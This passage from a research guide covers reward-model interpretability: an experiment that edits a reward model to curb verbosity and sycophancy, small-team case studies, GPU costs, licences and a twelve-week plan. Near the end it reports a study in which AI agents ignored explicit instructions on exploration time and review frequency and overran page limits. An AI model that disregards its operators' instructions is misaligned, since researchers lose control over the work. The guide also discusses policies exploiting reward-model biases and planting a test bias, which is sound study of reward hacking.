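Qwen's answers grew by 57 words on average with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one, so the edits prevented about four fifths of the increase. Llama's answers became shorter than before training. The edits to the score therefore also changed the policies, at least in length and verbosity. The sycophancy scores are so low that the differences between them may be noise.

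An edit that only damaged the reward model could also keep a policy from becoming wordier, because the policy would learn less overall. Two results count against this explanation. Qwen's quality improved more with the edited reward model than with the original, and Llama's verbosity fell below its starting level. Training a third policy with a reward model edited by the same amount in a random direction would show whether damage alone has the same effect.

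The experiment used only one reward model. The edited version combined several corrections, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The grader looked for two faults already on the researchers' list. If the policies had started to exploit some other bias, these scores might not have shown it. Planting a bias in the reward model would make the test more precise. Researchers could train the reward model to favour recipes with chocolate, remove that preference from w_r, and count how often the new policy's recipes contain chocolate.

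## How small groups have done this work and how to organise it

Much of the early work on open reward models came from teams of one to seven people using rented hardware. Their posts, papers and code repositories document how they divided the work, what it cost and what they missed.

### A problem list with a shared sheet

After Neel Nanda published his list of open problems, Jay Bailey turned it into a public spreadsheet so that people could find collaborators. For each problem, the spreadsheet has columns for finished work, people who have started or want to start, and people who need a collaborator or mentor. Contributors date their entries so that readers can tell whether an entry is one day old or two years old.

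Some parts of the sheet filled up quickly, with one contributor claiming five problems about toy models within three weeks in spring 2023. On the sheet's reinforcement learning page, *RL interpretability*, only one of 21 problems has a name beside it, and none of the four about RLHF do. Yet at least two groups were studying reward models in 2023. An empty row is therefore weak evidence that nobody is working on a problem, so a new team should also search recent papers and ask in public channels.

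### From a hackathon to a published search

EleutherAI, whose blog carried Curt Tigges's GPT-2 demonstration, is an open research group that works largely through a public Discord server. Many of its contributors also belonged to the New England RLHF Hackers, who held their second hackathon at Brown University on 8 October 2023. The group published each team's work, however preliminary, and invited anyone who could travel to join the next event. One team continued a project from the first hackathon, building a dataset of 200,000 conversations in which a chatbot must avoid a forbidden subject.

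At the same event, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Features in Reward Models*, Wright and Smith trained an SAE on one layer of a reward model that someone else had uploaded. They removed the SAE's features one at a time and recorded the change in reward. They said they had only glanced at the features, and they still wanted to compare an answer to a question about pregnancy with a version that used euphemisms to say the same thing.

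Logan Smith, listed in the event's citation as Logan Riggs, published the fuller search with Jannik Brinkmann in 2024. Brinkmann trained the SAEs, while Riggs looked for influential features and wrote the test texts. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs says that without Brinkmann the project would have taken too much effort to start. They released the code, the SAEs and the 125 million tokens of training text, and linked to the reward model, so another group can skip the slowest step.

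A reader asked Riggs which features hadn't worked, and he named two groups of them. The reader replied that such failures belonged in the post, and Riggs added them to its main takeaways. He then moved on to other projects but offered to help anyone who continued this one. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, linked to the post in its February 2025 list of technical AI safety research it wanted to fund.

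### The Apart Research team

Apart Research supports AI safety projects by people who often work elsewhere. Luke Marks, Amirali Abdullah, Rauno Arike and a pseudonymous fourth member ran its 2023 pilot on learned rewards. Fazl Barez supervised, and Riggs advised on the autoencoders and experimental design. In their forum post, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses, announced a more thorough paper and asked interested readers to get in touch.

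The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024 with seven authors, including researchers from Cambridge and Oxford. The team released its code in Apart Research's *Interpreting-Reward-Models* repository, which contains scripts for training policies with PPO, training autoencoders on them and classifying the features. Abdullah listed further tasks there in April 2024, and they were still open in June. One was to train autoencoders on the difference between a base model's activations and a trained model's. The pilot post had already proposed something similar, and Anthropic's crosscoders later served the same purpose.

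A larger team did not mean better controls, since the paper left out the comparison with base models that the pilot had included.

### reward-lens, the work of one person

Working alone, Nadaf built the *reward-lens* library, ran its experiments and wrote the paper. The library works with reward models built from Llama, Mistral and Gemma 2, and he estimates that supporting an unusual design takes about fifty lines of code. He also published a list of experiments that he had not run. Within five months, *BiasReducer* reported an experiment similar to one of them.

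Because Nadaf worked alone, nobody else checked his results. The package's page shows sample output in which the Skywork reward model rewards length, a confident tone and formatting, but in the paper the same model penalises all three. The sample may be only an illustration, but the page doesn't label it as one. Mismatched text lengths also undermine his patching results, an error a colleague could have found by printing two token counts.

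### What the work costs

Marks and colleagues finetuned each small model for about 6 hours on one A10, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, except for Gemma 2B, which needed a larger card. For 11 combinations of model and task, that comes to about 66 hours. Training autoencoders on five layers of one small model took about 4 hours on one A100, a faster card.

Work on an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes longer. Nadaf gives 8 to 24 hours on an A100 to train an SAE on one layer, and about 30 minutes to patch all 64 blocks for one preference pair. Patching 200 pairs would take about 100 GPU-hours.

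In mid-November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed the cheapest A100 at $0.534 an hour and the cheapest A10 at $0.241. For the newer H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour for actual rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. The table shows what each job would cost at the cheapest listed price for the card the researchers used and, in the last column, at the H100 price of $2.74. The last column is an overestimate because an H100 would finish sooner.

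| Job | GPU-hours | Cheapest listing | At $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune one small model (A10) | 6 | $1.45 | $16 |
| Train autoencoders on five layers of a small model (A100) | 4 | $2.14 | $11 |
| Train one SAE on an 8B reward model (A100) | 8–24 | $4–13 | $22–66 |
| Patch all blocks for one pair (A100) | 0.5 | $0.27 | $1.37 |
| Patch all blocks for 200 pairs (A100) | 100 | $53 | $274 |

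A team should budget with the last column, because the cheapest listings are unreliable. Within a week, the cheapest A100 listing had doubled in price and the cheapest A10 had fallen by 71%. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, citing figures from the investment firm a16z, that H100 rents have risen 35% since January and that even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent.

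Faster code could save more money than a cheaper card. According to the package's page, tracing one pair through the network takes two forward passes and about 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds per pass. Patching 64 blocks takes 128 passes, which at that speed would take a little over 5 minutes rather than 30. Something other than the passes, perhaps copying activations between the card and main memory, must take up most of the time. Without that overhead, 200 pairs would take about 18 hours.

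The minimum hardware depends on GPU memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at two bytes each, and activations need more. Nadaf lists 16 GB cards as enough for the simpler analyses, but 24 GB is a safer minimum.

### Choosing models, data and tools

These resources cover most of the experiments described so far.

| Resource | What it offers | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model with one reward direction | Skywork Community License and Llama 3.1 terms |
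| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Reward model with 19 ratings | Llama 3 licence |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base model, a checkpoint after each training stage, and a reward model | Apache 2.0 |
| Pythia | Base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Apache 2.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness | MIT |
| HelpSteer2 | Answers with ratings | CC BY 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preference pairs on safety | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
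| RewardBench | Test pairs for reward models | ODC-BY |
| *reward-lens* | Attribution, patching and SAEs for reward models | MIT |
| TRL | Training with DPO, PPO and GRPO | Apache 2.0 |

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the material, even commercially, as long as they keep the notices. CC BY and ODC-BY require attribution, and CC BY-NC also rules out commercial use, which matters if a team member works for a company. The Llama licences permit research, modification and redistribution, but add naming rules and a use policy. A Llama-based reward model edited with *reward-lens* still falls under Llama's terms, because a tool's licence doesn't replace the model's. Terms can change between versions, so a team should save the licence together with the exact version of the weights.

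Skywork is an easier reward model to start with than ArmoRM, because ArmoRM's reward direction changes with the prompt. For studying a policy, OLMo 2 is useful because it has separate checkpoints after supervised finetuning and after DPO, so a team can measure what DPO alone changed. Comparing Llama's base and Instruct versions can't isolate that change. However, OLMo 2's last training stage used answers that a program could check, so the released reward model did not supply the reward for the final policy. A group that wants a policy and the exact reward model used to train it will have to train a small policy itself.

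For newcomers, Barez and colleagues have released notebooks that reproduce key findings of the methods in their survey.

### Shared compute, mentors and funding

The National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open models and lets researchers run experiments on their activations without renting a GPU. A team should first check whether it can load a reward model there.

MATS and SPAR have paired people new to AI safety research with mentors, and the Long-Term Future Fund has made grants to individuals and small teams. Dates, stipends and compute allowances vary from round to round. Hardware costs are low enough that a team can begin before any application succeeds, and a finished replication would strengthen the application. An experienced person's time is usually the hardest thing to get. The Apart pilot's team asked for and got comments from Riggs, who was working on the same kind of autoencoder.

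### A twelve-week plan for three people

The plan needs a question that three people can answer in a few weeks. For example, they could ask which blocks of a reward model lower the score of a correct answer when it opens with a hedge. Fein and colleagues have already measured this bias in five reward models. The team should start with one of those five, so that it can repeat a published measurement before trying anything new.

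Every question in the dataset has two versions of one correct answer. One opens with a hedge and the other with a neutral phrase of the same number of tokens. The rest of the answer is identical and occupies the same token positions, so a difference in score cannot come from length or shifted positions.

The three roles separate running an experiment from checking it:

- The experimenter writes and runs the code that reads and changes activations.
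- The data keeper builds the text pairs and stores the held-out ones where the experimenter can't see them.
- The checker writes the baselines and recalculates every important number from the raw scores.

| Weeks | Work | Lead | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write a one-page plan, search for earlier work, load the model, build 40 development pairs and 200 held-out pairs | Data keeper | Someone has already answered the question |
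| 3–4 | Repeat the published measurement | Experimenter | The hedge doesn't lower the score |
| 5–6 | Run the simple baselines | Checker | A baseline already answers the question |
| 7–8 | Patch all 64 blocks on the development pairs and choose four | Experimenter | No four blocks restore a quarter of the lost score |
| 9 | Run the held-out test once | Checker | The result misses the target set in week 2 |
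| 10 | Repeat on a second model | Experimenter | The second model doesn't penalise hedges |
| 11–12 | Write up and release everything | All three | |

In the first week, the team should test whether the contributions of all the blocks add up to the model's own reward. According to Nadaf, the sum should match almost exactly. This holds only if the code accounts for the final normalisation. One pair is enough for the test.

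If the replication fails, the team should first look for a mistake in its own set-up, ideally by writing to the original researchers. If the effect still doesn't appear, the team treats the failed replication as its result and moves to a reserve question it chose in week 2.

Two baselines are useful. The first removes the average difference between hedged and neutral activations at the last layer, which takes minutes. If this works and the team only wants to repair the reward model, it can stop there. The second picks the last four feed-forward blocks, because their large attributions suggest that they matter most. Four blocks chosen by patching are interesting only if they beat these four.

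For the causal test, the experimenter copies last-token activations from the neutral run into the hedged run and measures how much of the lost score returns. The test compares the four chosen blocks with the last four feed-forward blocks and with four random ones. The team might decide in week 2 that the chosen blocks must restore at least half of the lost score, and clearly more than either of the other groups. If the chosen blocks fall short, the team doesn't pick new ones and try again on the same pairs.

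With 200 held-out pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about ±0.14 standard deviations. With 30 pairs, the minimum Nadaf recommends for bias tests, it is ±0.36. The width matters most when a test finds no effect, because a narrow interval around zero is evidence that the effect is small or absent, while a wide one shows only that the test was too weak.

At Nadaf's speed, patching 40 development pairs takes 20 hours. Testing three groups of blocks on 200 held-out pairs takes about 5 more hours if the code patches all the blocks in a group at once. Two models therefore need about 50 hours. Doubling that to allow for mistakes gives 100 hours, which would cost between $53 and $274.

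The second model should have a different base model, because Christian and colleagues showed that reward models inherit preferences from their base. If the project falls behind, the team should drop the second model before it drops a baseline or the held-out test, because a well-checked result on one model is more useful than doubtful results on two.

Whatever the outcome, the release should contain the text pairs, raw scores, code, exact model versions and the plan from week 2. It should also list what the team tried that didn't work, as Riggs did after his reader's question. If the team edited the reward model, a script that recreates the edit is simpler to share than new weights, since others can download the original model.

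### AI agents as research assistants

AI agents can do much of the programming in such a project, but there is good reason to leave the research decisions to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. One was about the personas of language models and how to control them, which is close to the work described here, and the other was about detecting unfamiliar inputs to models for tabular data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and rented GPUs, and the original authors then reviewed the paper it wrote.

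The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. They began with hypotheses similar to the original authors', then discarded them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. After a few signals failed, the other agent concluded that a model's internals offered no useful signal, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

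Criticism did not improve the agents' work much. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, so a team should worry mainly about weak experiments that the agent reports honestly.

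Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when one of the questions was repeated with different agent software. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

In the twelve-week plan, agents are best suited to tasks with a known right answer. For example, an agent could speed up the patching code. The team could then check that replacing an activation with itself leaves the score unchanged, and that patching and attribution agree for the last feed-forward block. People should choose the question, read the text pairs and decide when to stop.

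Written rules are not enough to enforce that division. The agents ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore and how often to seek reviews, and both papers ran over the nine-page limit. The held-out pairs should therefore be kept on a machine the agent can't reach, and the team should set a hard spending cap. One agent used a little over a third of its credit and the other about 40%, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200 each, which is several times what the patching in this plan would cost.

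### What small groups cannot reach

Large laboratories keep most of their reward models private, so outsiders can't analyse them with tools such as Nadaf's. Outsiders can still test how a private policy behaves, but they can't tell whether a habit came from the reward model, a written rule or example answers.

Some open models are also too large for small groups to run. The weights of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward take up 680 GB at two bytes per parameter, so just holding them in memory requires nine 80 GB cards. NVIDIA's comparison of sizes suggests that results from smaller reward models may not hold for larger ones.

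Small groups can make their tests easy for a laboratory to repeat by publishing them as sets of text pairs. Scoring 200 pairs takes minutes and needs no access to activations, and a laboratory could do it on its private reward model without revealing the weights. Outsiders would learn the result only if the laboratory published it.
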